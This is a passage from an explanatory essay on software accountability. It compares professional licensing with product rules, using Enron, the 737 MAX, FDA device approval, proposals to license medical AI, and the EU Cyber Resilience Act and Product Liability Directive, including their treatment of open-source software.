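Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001, soon after admitting that it had overstated its profits by almost $600 million. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $52 million, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Carl Bass, a partner who gave Andersen's auditors technical advice, objected to some of Enron's accounting. Enron complained about him, and Andersen stopped him from advising on the Enron audit.

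Bass and the partners who overruled him were all licensed accountants. Their shared code should have made it hard to find someone to approve work he had objected to, but other licensed accountants at Andersen were willing to do so. They may have read the rules differently or been thinking about the fees.

Congress responded to Enron and the 737 MAX crashes in nearly opposite ways. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act, passed after Enron, put more controls on the firms in a licensed profession. After the crashes, Congress gave more protection to individuals in a system of product approval. It required the FAA to approve the people that companies like Boeing choose to act on the agency's behalf, and made it illegal for company managers to interfere with those people.

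### Medical devices and licences for medical AI

Approval is usually less demanding for medical devices than for aircraft. The US Food and Drug Administration requires evidence that the riskiest devices, such as pacemakers, are safe and effective. Most moderate-risk devices, such as infusion pumps, only have to be about as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. The manufacturer also submits records of how it designed and tested the software, in more detail if a fault could kill or seriously injure someone. Because software changes constantly, the agency can approve a plan for future updates together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those updates without applying again.

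A 2026 proposal would license medical AI much as states license doctors. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model bill from the Cicero Institute, an American policy group, that would let a company diagnose, treat and prescribe through AI without a human supervising each case. If a state took more than 90 days to decide on an application, the company would automatically get a provisional licence based on its own sworn statement. The company would have to name a doctor as medical director, but that doctor would not automatically be liable for the AI's decisions. Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa. In October the American Medical Association published its own framework, under which an AI system could be authorised for a defined clinical task based on evidence of its performance. The association said this would not be a licence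 to practise medicine, and it wants developers, hospitals and doctors each to answer for what they could have prevented. Because the Cicero licence would bind a company, which a state could fine or bar, it is closer to a lenient form of product approval than to a doctor's licence.

### Two European laws on software products

Unlike software in aircraft and medical devices, most software reaches the market without anyone's approval. The European Union has passed two laws that cover much more of it. One requires companies to make their products secure, and the other requires them to compensate people harmed by defective products.

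The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers software and hardware that connects to a device or network. It leaves out medical devices, certified aviation products and most cars, which have their own rules, and a bakery's ordinary website would also fall outside it. A manufacturer must:

- assess the security risks and keep a written record
- sell the product without known vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit
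- make the default settings secure
- fix vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for as long as people are likely to use the product if that is shorter

Most manufacturers can check their own compliance. Makers of more sensitive products, such as smart door locks and baby monitors, need an outside assessor unless they follow recognised standards. The maximum fine for breaking the main duties is €15 million or 2.5 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

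When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it has 24 hours to warn the authorities and 72 hours to send more details. It must also tell the affected users. Similar deadlines apply to severe security incidents. The European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) confirms that these reporting duties took effect in September, and they apply even to products already on sale.

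The other law is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. It treats software as a product, including software a company gives away as part of its business. The manufacturer must pay for death, injury, damage to private property, and loss of data the owner did not use for work. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's representative, and in some cases from a warehouse company, shop or online marketplace. A contract can't take away these rights.

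| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: rules for the bodies that assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: duty to report exploited flaws and severe incidents |
| 9 December 2026 | Product Liability Directive: products that reach the market from this date |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: all remaining duties, for new and substantially modified products |

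The Directive originally covered products placed on the market after 9 December, but the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed this to after 8 December. Products placed on the market before then stay under the previous directive, from 1985. Each country has to put the new rules into its own law. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that Germany's version will cover apps and AI systems from 9 December.

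### The dosing program under European law

Suppose the freelancer who wrote the drug-dosing program had sold it to an Irish hospital in 2027. The injured boy's family would have to prove that the program was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this caused the injury, but they would not have to prove that the freelancer was careless. A court would consider how people could be expected to use the program, and a nurse could easily confuse pounds with kilograms. The nurse's mistake would not reduce what the freelancer owed the boy, though the freelancer might be able to recover some of the money from the hospital.

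The freelancer could escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That would be almost impossible for a missing check that takes a day to write. Other developers' habits would not decide the case, although they would under customary care.

Knight and Leveson were wary of product liability as well as malpractice. They thought American juries had caused "enormous problems" by judging engineering designs in product liability cases, and that this had led to major changes in the law. The risk is probably smaller in Europe, where judges decide most of these cases.

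The Directive does not cover most purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses their money. A negligent accountant's client is better protected against financial loss.

Some European politicians want to go further for AI. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in the European Parliament, where socialist and Green members wanted a new law. "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative," said Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the EU already had a full set of rules in its AI Act, though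 parts of that law are not yet in force.

### Who can afford to comply

Licensing costs a company money for each engineer, while product rules cost it money for each product, however many copies it sells. Suppose the documents and tests for one product cost €60,000. A company that sells a million copies can recover this by charging 6 cents more per copy, but a two-person firm that sells 500 copies would have to charge €120 more. If a licence cost €10,000 per engineer, the small firm would pay €20,000 and a company with 2,000 engineers would pay €20 million. With these invented figures, the small firm would prefer licensing and the large company would prefer product rules.

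The European laws give small firms some relief. The smallest can use simplified documents, and the authorities can't fine them for missing the 24-hour deadline. A small firm that supplies software for another company's product can also agree with that company that it won't have to reimburse any compensation the company pays. But an injured person may still claim directly from the small firm, so insurance would be wise.

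### Who knows what went wrong

A patient harmed by a program usually can't see its code or find out which engineer made the mistake. In a malpractice case, the patient would have to show what a particular professional did wrong. Under the Product Liability Directive, the patient doesn't have to. Once the patient has a plausible case, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, and if the company doesn't, the court will presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The court will also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.

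This puts the burden on the party with the records, which seems fair. But a company can only report or hand over what it knows, and engineers often know about a problem before their managers do. They may also know things their managers would rather not write down. A licensed engineer's duty to report a danger could bring out such information before anyone was hurt, if the engineer was willing to risk losing the job.

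### Whether individuals feel responsible

The company pays any fines and compensation, so the engineer who caused the harm may lose nothing. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had misled the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one employee, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. By contrast, both engineers responsible for the Hyatt Regency walkways lost their licences.

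A company that has paid a large fine can dismiss careless engineers or stop promoting them, so its staff have some reason to take care. But it can also reward them for finishing on time, and that reward comes much sooner. The Cyber Resilience Act does little to change this, because the manufacturer must draw up a declaration that its product complies but is itself legally responsible for it, rather than the employee who signs.

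Holding the company responsible can also be fairer. If 200 people worked on a program and a fault came from the way their parts fitted together, a board that had to punish somebody might pick the wrong person. The distinction hardly matters for a freelancer, who is both the manufacturer and the engineer.

### What happens to free and open-source work

A licensing law causes problems whether it covers volunteers or exempts them. Product rules can avoid these problems because they can apply to the company that sells the finished product.

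Both European laws do roughly this. The Product Liability Directive does not apply to open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, and the Cyber Resilience Act exempts people who only contribute code to somebody else's project. A company that puts the code in its own product must check that it doesn't make the product insecure. If the company finds a vulnerability in the code, it must tell whoever maintains it, fix the flaw in its own product, and share any fix it has written for the original code.

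The Act also creates a category of "open-source software stewards" for foundations and other organisations that support projects intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a written security policy and report some vulnerabilities and incidents, but they can't be fined.

The boundary is less clear for people who earn a little from their work. A developer can accept donations without aiming to make a profit, but charging more than cost for technical support may count as commercial activity, which could make the developer a manufacturer with all of a manufacturer's duties.

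These rules might not have stopped the attack on XZ Utils. Jia Tan hid the malicious code well enough that an ordinary check by a company using the tool could easily have missed it. But companies selling products that contained the code would have had to deal with the vulnerability once they knew about it. The volunteers who had maintained XZ Utils for free would have had no obligation to those companies' customers.
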